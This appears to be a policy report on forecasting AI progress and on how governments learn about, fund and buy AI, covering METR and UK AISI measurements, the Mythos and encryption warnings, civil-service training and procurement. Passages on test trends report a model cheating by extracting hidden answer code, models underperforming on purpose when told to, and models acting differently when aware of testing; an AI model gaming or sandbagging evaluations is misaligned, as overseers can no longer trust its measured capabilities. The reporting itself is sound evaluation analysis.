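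By February 2026 UK AISI had cut its internal estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, counting from late 2024, as it later disclosed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any single model changed the estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above even that trend. UK AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

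Part of the change probably comes from the different periods the estimates cover. The data in the December report went back to early 2023, while the February estimate began with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Planners still have to choose between the estimates, and a department that relied on the public report in early 2026 would have expected eightfold growth over two years, while the government's own testers had figures that implied 34-fold growth.

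### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys can cover questions that have no trend line, such as when AI could do most office work. They turn people's judgements into a range of dates or probabilities. Negele and colleagues combined expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then checked whether shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms would rule out fast progress. They concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

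A wide range of forecast dates for AGI reflects real uncertainty, but a department can't build a procurement plan on it. Survey respondents may also mean different things by AGI, because experts dispute the definition. And their answers can all shift at once when respondents react to the same news.

In November 2026, METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was comparing this with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Within days, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project had revised their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect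 that during 2027 a company could do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Officials should be careful about counting this as agreement among several forecasters, because the revision relied heavily on one estimate and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind it. METR acknowledged that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret what they saw. Some public evidence also supports the revision. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

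The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments a broader view. More than 100 experts wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It sets out evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, how that might change, and what risks follow, but makes no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy. It gives ministers an account backed by governments with different interests, which a think tank's survey cannot. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the team began issuing shorter updates after the first edition because an annual report could not keep up.

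### Scenarios

Scenario writers start from open questions rather than a trend. They pick the most important ones, combine different possible answers, and describe the world each combination would produce. An official can then ask how a plan would fare in each world.

In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In the first, powerful but unpredictable open models cause serious incidents. In the second, automation disrupts the workforce. In the third, there are many moderately capable systems and misuse is widespread. In the fourth, a company launches what it says is AGI, and in the fifth, AI falls short of investors' expectations. A tax authority that had let its caseworkers go would regret it most in the fifth scenario.

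The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has set out four paths to 2030 that it considers plausible. They differ only in speed: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. This is a simpler tool for a department with little time, which only has to ask what it would regret under each path.

Government and OECD scenarios do not include probabilities, so officials cannot use them to work out how much to spend on preparing for each possibility. Readers also tend to remember the most vivid scenario and treat it as the prediction. The future may also turn out differently from all of the scenarios.

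A scenario with dates can be checked against events. *AI 2027*, which members of the AI Futures Project wrote in 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. Using METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times, which puts events five months ahead of the scenario. Naam compared the scenario with records from inside OpenAI and Google and found that its figures for the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success were more than 110 times too high. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns the pace of AI development and the second concerns the length of everyday research tasks that a model can finish reliably. A department that wants to use *AI 2027* has to decide which of these its plan depends on.

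### Warning indicators

An indicator agreed in advance ties a measurement to a decision. It needs a test, a threshold, someone to run the test and a planned response, and the result is either yes or no. A tax authority, for example, could agree in January 2027 to revisit its plans for handling appeals if a publicly available model correctly decides 95% of a sealed set of old cases. Setting the threshold early makes it harder for officials to explain away an awkward result. UK AISI's strategic awareness team does similar work at the national level, watching for warning signs.

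The OECD's AI Capability Indicators could supply thresholds for a wider range of work. They rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, social interaction, creativity and handling objects, on a scale from one to five, where five is full human equivalence. The first version, in 2025, rated AI no higher than three on any ability. Five levels are too coarse to track monthly progress, but they are more useful to a labour ministry concerned with nursing or warehouse work than a time horizon for software tasks, which doesn't cover those jobs.

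An indicator fails if its test becomes unreliable near the threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If a government had set a threshold of 40 hours, whether the model reached it would have depended on how those attempts were scored.

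METR still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold OpenAI had set for the most serious level of AI self-improvement. METR considered none of its three figures robust, so it relied on other scores that OpenAI supplied and on extrapolating the long-term trend.

A model might also do worse in a test than in use. UK AISI confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models doing so unprompted and found no cases, although a few times a model noted that it was in a test and acted differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem, according to a summary by the analyst Aryamehr Fattahi, who wrote that it makes tests less reliable. Officials can reduce the danger by adding indicators that do not come from tests, such as incidents or the share of real cases that staff have to correct.

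### Why test trends can mislead

Tests have too few difficult tasks to measure the most capable models well. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used until this autumn, in which only five of 228 tasks take people that long. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. At UK AISI, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest cyber tasks on every attempt, so testers could tell that its ability exceeded what the tasks could measure, but not by how much.

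When models approach the limit of what a test can measure, small technical choices can noticeably change the estimates. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Harder tests address this problem, and METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. New tasks extend the range a test can measure, but they also make results harder to compare with earlier ones, so part of any change in the trend may come from the tasks.

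Test results can also understate a model's abilities if testers limit the number of tokens, or small chunks of text, it can process. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks cyber abilities over time, so that it can compare old models with new ones, but an attacker with enough money could use more. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

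Unreleased models are a second reason to think the public trend lags behind actual capabilities. Metavert reports that in early 2026 METR put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. METR judged that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50% and three to four hours for 80%. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the gap at 80% is a lead of four to six months. This matters a great deal to security planners. A steady lead makes no difference to the tax authority, which can only buy released models, because those keep arriving at the same intervals.

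One argument that trends overstate progress is that real work is messier than the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire who knows nothing about the project, and an experienced employee might need much less time. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics because they can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

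A model's time horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours at 50% success but about three hours at 80%. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

Naam makes the strongest version of this argument. He reconstructs a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026. He reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which implies a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR measured a horizon of about three hours for an April model, and reaching 26.7 hours by September would require it to double every seven weeks, far faster than any measured trend. METR's three hours is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

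Naam lists other objections from critics, who say that the index he converts from may be unsuitable, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies whose records he uses, and that some tasks in those records may be impossible. METR responds to the general worry by noting that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. If the gap between tests and real work stays at 15-fold, AI's performance on real work will trail its performance on tests by about 16 months, and the tax authority can shift its dates accordingly.

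However, Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If so, adding a fixed delay would not be enough, and officials should instead use the rate of increase measured on real work. Four or five months of records from one company are not enough to settle the question. Departments could add evidence by timing their own tasks and repeating the same trial with each new model.

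### How official forecasts have turned out

In a 2025 speech on the EU budget, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, which runs from 2021 to 2027, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected it "already next year", meaning 2026. The expected date had become more than two decades earlier within one budget period.

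The old date was plainly too late for reasoning with checkable answers, where models now finish a week of human work. Whether the new date was right depends on what "approach human reasoning" means. One could cite METR's software tasks as evidence that it was, or the useless AI-designed evaluations as evidence that it was not. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan is just as hard to judge, because it anticipates that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI but gives no date or test.

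UK AISI's statements are easier to check, even though it does not call them forecasts. Later models improved faster than its eight-month doubling time implied. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber attacks, with low success rates on two of the first three steps in one simulated network. In tests it reported the following year, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Those networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

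These mistaken forecasts all predicted slower progress than occurred, but there are too few to establish a pattern, and they concern tests rather than work. Governments have seldom published forecasts specific enough to check. Cotra could check hers within two months because it gave a measure, a date and a range of probabilities. An interior ministry could do the same for live translation of interviews by recording the error rate it expects by a given month and how confident it is.

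## How knowledge of AI reaches ministers and departments

A forecast can change a tax authority's plans only if someone there hears about it in time and can work out what it means for tax. Governments spread knowledge of AI through private briefings, science advisers, chief AI officers, training courses, crisis exercises and secondments, and officials also learn by using AI themselves. Briefings are the quickest. Two warnings from American developers in 2026 began as briefings, and enough dates are public to trace how both moved through government.

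### The Mythos warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It feared that attackers would use the model before software makers had tested their defences against it. It gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so they could look for flaws in their products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

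Anthropic also briefed senior American officials on how the model could help attackers and defenders. A company official told Defense One (2026) that these included people at the cyber security agency CISA and at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. *Anthropic's "Mythos" Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (Forecast International, 2026) had reported the briefings by 10 April. So the two civilian agencies with the most obvious need to know about Mythos heard about it within days of the announcement, if not before.

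On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still did not have access to Mythos, although some other agencies did. CISA helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. Without access, it could repeat Anthropic's warning to them but could not check which flaws the model would find in the software they run.

Local bodies waited longer for official advice. California's cyber security centre (Cal-CSIC) issued a bulletin on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, and cleared it for unrestricted sharing. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) gives 14 April as the date of the release to partners, a week later than other accounts.

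*Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June federal agencies were asking for Mythos and for guidance on how to use it, but the White House, which had tried and failed to ban Anthropic's products, stayed silent. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 11 June that officials were considering having CISA scan federal networks with the model. By then, CISA had waited at least nine weeks for access.

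Meanwhile, Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5. Defense One (2026) reported in mid-June that the government had effectively banned it through export controls. Parts of the NSA then also lost access, according to DiMolfetta (2026). By then the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence.

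CISA's officials knew about Mythos in April, so better briefings would not have solved the agency's problem. They needed access to the model and a decision from the White House on whether they could use it, and that decision was tied to a dispute with the supplier.

### The cryptography warning

The second warning was about encryption, which protects bank transfers, messages and software updates. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody has known how to solve quickly. Governments were already planning to replace this type of encryption with *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

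*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Developers and the Trump administration had been discussing the danger privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei did not name his sources and could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

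On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, however, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

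These two messages are compatible. Replacing encryption takes years, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, so an operator may need to hurry even if nobody can read its data today. But officials did not say which methods were weak. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, and it was unclear whether the NSA was referring to that. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cyber security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

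Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It is unclear how long Britain had known. The Prime Minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*). Australian agencies also called for a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

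Britain's NCSC kept its existing deadlines, which require the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, but told organisations to act urgently to meet them. Whitehouse said some people had been wrong to treat those dates as optional. A presidential order in June had already given American agencies deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the main steps on their most important systems, and 2035 for everything else.

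On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they acted.

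A tax authority's head of security would have learned from these announcements that she should hurry, but not which of her systems were exposed. That may be enough, because she can respond in much the same way without knowing, by listing the systems that use older encryption and requiring post-quantum methods in new contracts. A secret briefing followed by a public instruction suits this kind of finding. It would not work if the finding were that models can now handle most routine appeals, because each department would need the details to decide what to change.

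Civilian departments are also far removed from the people with the most information. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangers like this. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, chairs the White House's AI task force. CISA was not on the task force when the White House promoted it in the autumn. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said this absence could hamper work with operators of critical infrastructure, though CISA did join the December warning. An education or labour ministry has a weaker claim to intelligence on AI than CISA does, and will usually receive it only if someone in the security agencies thinks to pass it on.

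### Science advisers, chief AI officers and exercises

A science adviser can explain what an AI test result means for a department's decisions. In Britain, the government has a chief scientific adviser, and so do most departments. An adviser who knows both the minister and the testers can answer a question in days. But one person may cover everything from animal disease to bridge design, and few advisers are specialists in AI. The adviser also needs security clearance to see secret results, and enough of the minister's attention for those results to inform decisions.

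The United States relies more on chief AI officers. The White House requires each agency to appoint one, and a council of these officers shares data, technical resources and good practice, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The White House budget office leads the council, whose members include representatives of the president's science office and the director of national intelligence, so the security agencies could use it to warn the labour department.

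A chief AI officer can pass on only what the agency knows. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports that the first chief AI officer of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, admitted he could not track which AI his department was using. American chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI and have duties in purchasing it, which gives them a reason to play down bad news. Most of their posts and the council itself have no basis in statute, so a new administration could abolish them.

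An accurate warning can still stall an agency if it comes without advice on what to do. The labour department's chief AI officer has noted that AI agents need stricter precautions than other AI tools, and CAISI reports that security concerns are holding back the use of agents in government. The America First Policy Institute wants NIST, CAISI's parent body, to publish guidance with different levels of protection for routine office work and for defence. Agencies could then act on the warning and still use agents.

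In a crisis exercise, ministers and officials act out an emergency over a day or two and learn about their own organisation. They may discover that nobody has the authority to switch off a failing system. A rehearsal of the encryption warning might have shown that two announcements on one day would confuse people. The benefit depends on whether the government acts on the lessons. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, but had not carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived.

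The White House has asked CAISI to help companies plan for incidents involving AI and to help update CISA's instructions for responding to cyberattacks. The America First Policy Institute counts 15 tasks for CAISI in the administration's AI Action Plan, including these two. The centre has only 20 to 30 full-time staff, and intelligence agencies are also sending them a growing number of requests. If the centre is overloaded, it will probably answer the most urgent security questions first and leave civilian departments waiting.

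### What training achieves

Training can reach far more officials than briefings can. Two members of UK AISI developed a course on frontier AI that has reached over 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. One of the developers, Peter Wallich, said demand was high. Britain has roughly half a million civil servants, so the course has reached fewer than one in a thousand. It could still matter a great deal if those 400 include the people who write contracts and brief ministers, but attendance figures do not show whether they do, or what participants did differently afterwards.

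InnovateUS, an American programme for public workers, has trained more than 250,000 people in AI, human-centred design and data analysis, including about 33,000 in Washington, DC and 29,000 in Indiana. It set up an observatory to study the results, which Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu describe in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. In the observatory's first report, 51% of trainees had never used generative AI before the training. Of those, 19% were unsure whether their employer allowed it.

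Together, these figures mean that about one trainee in ten was a non-user who did not know the rules. A clear message from the employer would help these people at almost no cost. The other non-users need something else, such as practice with AI or a reason to try it. Because the trainees signed up for a course, they may be more curious or less experienced than their colleagues, so the 51% is not a reliable estimate for the whole public workforce.

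The observatory found encouraging results for confidence after training. Rainie and Porumbescu say the next challenge is to find out whether what people learned changes their everyday work and improves services. Confidence is poor evidence of either, because a caseworker who feels sure of herself after a course may check the model's answers less carefully than before. A better study would randomly choose some offices to train several months before the others, and compare samples of work from both groups before the second group is trained.

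An earlier trial has the same weakness. Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. That figure is the employees' own estimate, and it cannot show how much the training added because they received the tool and the training together.

The evidence of what can go wrong without training is better, though it comes from single cases. Reboot Democracy cites a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to help with a court report without any training in AI. The worker entered confidential details about a family and did not notice that the chatbot's output understated signs of danger. A short course could have covered the rule about confidential data, but noticing the understated danger required knowledge of child protection and the habit of checking a model's output.

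In 2022 the US Congress ordered annual AI training for federal procurement staff, but it has reached too few of them. The programme had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, although the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff, according to the America First Policy Institute. The course also does not cover how to buy commercial software, which staff need to know when they buy AI. The institute proposes making the training part of the certificates that procurement staff already have to earn. That would raise attendance, but staff would still need refresher courses because material on what models can do soon goes out of date.

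### Learning by using AI

Officials who use AI every day learn about it without waiting for a course. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* reports that more than 1,000 people in two British departments were using Redbox, a government tool that summarises policy documents, in early 2025. Redbox worked better for their purposes than the free version of ChatGPT. Many people still based their idea of AI on that free version, and staff with good tools can quickly correct that idea.

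Ministers can use such tools to learn about a new subject before they meet their officials. The Institute for Government expected better-informed ministers to challenge advice more effectively, but worried that they might become attached to superficial talking points. It also found that models were weak on fast-moving subjects, including AI policy, because there was little written material to train them on. Web search has reduced this problem, but it cannot find results that a testing body keeps secret, so a minister who asks a chatbot about frontier AI will get only public information.

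Heavy use could also leave officials with less expertise. Junior policy staff have traditionally learned a subject by gathering evidence and summarising it, which models now do quickly. The Institute for Government suggested reserving some of this work for junior staff while the civil service tried other ways to train them, such as apprenticeships under senior officials or time working in frontline services. Reserving the work is somewhat less efficient now, but otherwise fewer people may later be able to tell when a model is wrong.

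Individual officials often don't pass on what they learn about AI. The think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 British civil servants and found that 30% used AI at work. Of those, 59% (about 18% of everyone surveyed) at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided, as Hill reports. These officials may know a lot about what AI can do in their jobs, but they have a reason to keep quiet. A department would learn more if it offered approved tools and let staff report past use of unapproved ones without punishment.

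### Hiring people who already understand AI

Governments can also hire specialists or bring them in temporarily. A person who has trained large models can recognise a misleading test result that an official who has only been briefed would accept. Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Most American federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned over $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute.

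Bonuses do little to close this gap. An agency can add up to 25% to an employee's salary, or 50% with approval from the federal personnel office, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. The office can lift that limit for a few critical posts. Agencies can already skip many of the usual hiring rules for technical AI jobs, so finding willing candidates is now a bigger problem than choosing between them.

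The US Tech Force, which the personnel office announced in December 2025, offers short stays instead of matching private-sector pay. It places groups of 1,000 fellows in agencies for one or two years. Most large agencies get a team of 30 to 40, with managers from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. That suggests many would accept lower pay for a while, though expressing interest is much easier than taking the job.

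Agencies have to pay the fellows themselves, which may discourage the poorest agencies from taking any. The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries, which would be $50,000 each for 1,000 fellows. A bigger weakness is that fellows may leave just as they come to understand the agency. The agency will then lose their knowledge unless they have worked alongside permanent staff.

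UK AISI has exemptions from normal hiring and pay rules, and has also tried "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. Wallich told GovInsider that obstacles remain. Rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists, and standard interview panels can fail to recognise unusual technical talent. Security clearance can take a long time and may shut out experts who have not lived in Britain for long. As a result, a foreign researcher who understands a dangerous capability better than any colleague may be unable to join meetings about it.

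Recruits from AI companies also bring conflicts of interest. An engineer who owns shares in a developer could gain or lose a lot of money from a government decision about its models. American ethics rules can require such recruits to give up most of their shares in technology companies, so taking a government job can cost them much more than the difference in salary. Recruits can instead keep their shares and stay out of decisions about the company, which costs them less. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an expert who cannot work on one of them cannot do a large part of the job.

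Part-time posts make conflicts of interest worse. The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. They would have up-to-date knowledge, which full-time officials lose within a year or two. But they might also learn about a competitor's unreleased model and return to their own employer the next day. Having reservists help agencies use AI would be safer than having them evaluate or buy it.

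Officials who hope to join a developer later may hesitate to offend it. A waiting period before they can take such a job would reduce this risk, but would also put off some of the best candidates for government posts. Governments can reduce this conflict of interest with fewer drawbacks by borrowing specialists from universities and nonprofit organisations, as an existing American scheme allows. These specialists usually have less experience with the newest models, because most people with that experience work for the developers.

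### Proposals for a standing duty to stay informed

Each of these channels depends on someone deciding to use it. Several proposals would instead require governments to keep up with AI on a regular schedule. In June 2025 the British think tank Policy Exchange called for an Office for Superintelligence, mandatory AI training for senior officials and an AI minister in every department, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. The AI ministers would sit on a council that kept five-year and ten-year plans up to date. The America First Policy Institute proposes a quarterly report on frontier AI, and Hill proposes an annual Technology Statement by British ministers.

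The British proposals borrow from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has assessed the UK government's finances since 2010. The US Congress once had its own technology adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

| Body or report | Author | Main readers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for Superintelligence (proposed) | Independent experts | Ministers and public bodies | How well prepared the government is |
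| Quarterly frontier report (proposed) | CAISI | Senior security officials, cabinet secretaries and some leaders in Congress | AI development and competition between countries |
| Technology Statement (proposed) | Ministers | Parliament and the public | Plans, results and remaining problems |
| OBR, since 2010 | Independent economists | Parliament and the public | Public finances |
| OTA, 1972 to 1995 | Expert staff working for Congress | Congress | Effects of new technology |

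The OBR has several advantages that an AI office would lack. It judges the government against numerical targets that ministers set themselves, and it has a legal right to the government's figures. It publishes its forecasts and later examines its own errors. Investors also pay attention to its forecasts. When the government announced large tax cuts without one in September 2022, the missing forecast added to the alarm as government bond prices fell.

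An Office for Superintelligence would have no agreed measure of readiness, and no investors would punish a minister who ignored it. Much of the information it needed would belong to private companies, many of them American. The office could begin with narrower questions that have clear answers, such as whether each department has named someone to follow AI, and when that person last changed a plan because of a new test result. An auditor can check both without predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

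The OTA's history suggests two further risks, slow work and loss of funding. Its full studies often took a year or more, which is too slow for questions about what models can do today, though slow studies can still help with lasting questions, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm. Congress closed the OTA in 1995 by ending its funding, even though it had a founding statute and a board drawn equally from both parties. Putting CAISI into law, as the America First Policy Institute wants, would therefore protect it only partly.

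A quarterly report would keep up with AI progress better than an annual one. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8-fold in a quarter but tenfold in a year. CAISI would draw partly on confidential reports that companies volunteered, so a company could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. The report is also meant mostly for national security officials and would mostly cover national security. The labour secretary would receive it, but might find little in it about which jobs AI could soon do. A short public section on civilian uses would make the report much more useful to the rest of government.

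The Technology Statement is instead meant to get ministers to pay attention to digital projects. Hill argues that senior officials neglect these projects because ministers take no interest in them, and that a fixed date in Parliament would give ministers a reason to ask questions. The argument appears alongside a Re:State paper supported by Accenture, a consulting firm that sells technology services to governments. The proposal still makes sense, but ministers would be describing their own results, so an independent body would need to check their claims, as the OBR checks the Budget.

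A quarterly report and an annual statement could work together if departments had to reply. Within a month of each report, for example, every department could state in writing which of its plans the findings had changed, or explain why none had. Replying would take skilled staff away from other work, and some departments would send the same empty answer every quarter. An auditor could compare the answers with the contracts each department later signed. In the Mythos case, a similar deadline might have forced the White House to decide in April or May whether CISA could use the model.

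## How government departments buy and deploy AI

An agency needs more than permission to use a model before its staff can work with it. A tax authority that wants to buy an assistant to summarise taxpayers' letters and draft replies, for example, must find the money, sign a contract, pass a security review, connect the assistant to taxpayers' records and run a pilot before caseworkers can use it. Each step can take months, and a delay at one can undo work done at another. If security approval takes a year, the supplier may have replaced the model before the pilot starts.

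### The business case and the budget

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, advises agencies in its guide *Buy SI* to define the problem before they look at products. (SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI.) For the tax authority, the problem might be that people wait six weeks for a reply. If the authority writes that down, it can later measure whether the wait has become shorter.

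American agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which drew on interviews with technologists at eight agencies. They therefore have to estimate what a tool will cost before anyone knows which models will exist when they can spend the money.

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 so that agencies could apply for technology funding between budgets. It has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. A call for AI proposals led to $51 million of awards, including $18.2 million for the State Department to use generative AI in diplomacy. But applicants have to produce detailed plans covering several years, the kind of forecasting the fund was supposed to spare them. They also generally have to repay the money from later savings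 or budgets, and Brookings found that uncertainty about repayment may discourage agency leaders from applying.

The Pentagon has an extra problem, known as the "color of money". It must label spending as research, procurement or maintenance, but a software supplier does all three at once, because it keeps improving a product that customers are already using. The America First Policy Institute reports that this mismatch routinely delays software purchases by months and sometimes prevents them altogether. Since 2019 a pilot scheme has let the Pentagon use small amounts of research money for all three purposes, and the institute wants Congress to allow the same for AI. Congress would give up some control, since the labels help it check that the military spends money as intended.

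### Britain's missing purchasing route

British departments buy most of their technology through *frameworks*, which are lists of suppliers that have already agreed to standard terms. A department can choose from the list without running a full competition.

In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each promising cooperation on AI in the public sector. As Hill points out, each memorandum says that it does not affect future purchasing decisions, so a department could not use it to buy anything. In October 2026 none of the three companies was on any of the four main technology frameworks, which include G-Cloud 14 and the one set up specifically for AI.

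Departments can get around this by using their existing contracts with cloud companies, some of which resell access to other firms' models, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. But civil servants told Re:State, Hill's think tank, that their commercial teams did not know whether buying one company's AI through another counted as a new purchase. These teams also tend to expect a long competition, although the Procurement Act allows a more flexible procedure. And nobody wants to be responsible for choosing a supplier the department cannot leave.

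About 20,000 officials tried Microsoft's Copilot, which runs largely on OpenAI's models, in a government trial in late 2024, so Hill's conclusion that a mid-sized department wanting to try a frontier model "has nowhere to go" is too strong. But departments lack a clear way to buy from the developers themselves, which would give them the newest models and a say over the terms. It is uncertain who would fix this, because Britain's new Prime Minister and new Cabinet Secretary have both promised to reorganise the centre of government, according to Re:State's *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (2026).

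### America's one-dollar deals and what followed

By contrast, the US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates with each supplier once for the whole government, under a programme called OneGov, and agencies then order from its standing catalogue. In August 2025 it announced a price of $1 per agency for ChatGPT Enterprise. It then offered Claude at the same price to all three branches of government, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. Agencies order all three products through a reseller, so they don't face the question of how to buy, which puzzled British commercial teams.

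A GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026) that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, making them available to about 3.4 million people. The reseller Carahsoft limited the $1 Claude offer to the basic versions of Haiku and Sonnet, which are smaller than Anthropic's most capable models. Officials who learned about AI from that offer would have underestimated what the most capable models could do.

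The cheap prices were promotional, and two of the three have ended.

| Product | Price from August 2025 | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can compare models from several suppliers. It was free at first, but GSA now charges a platform fee and passes on the cost of use.

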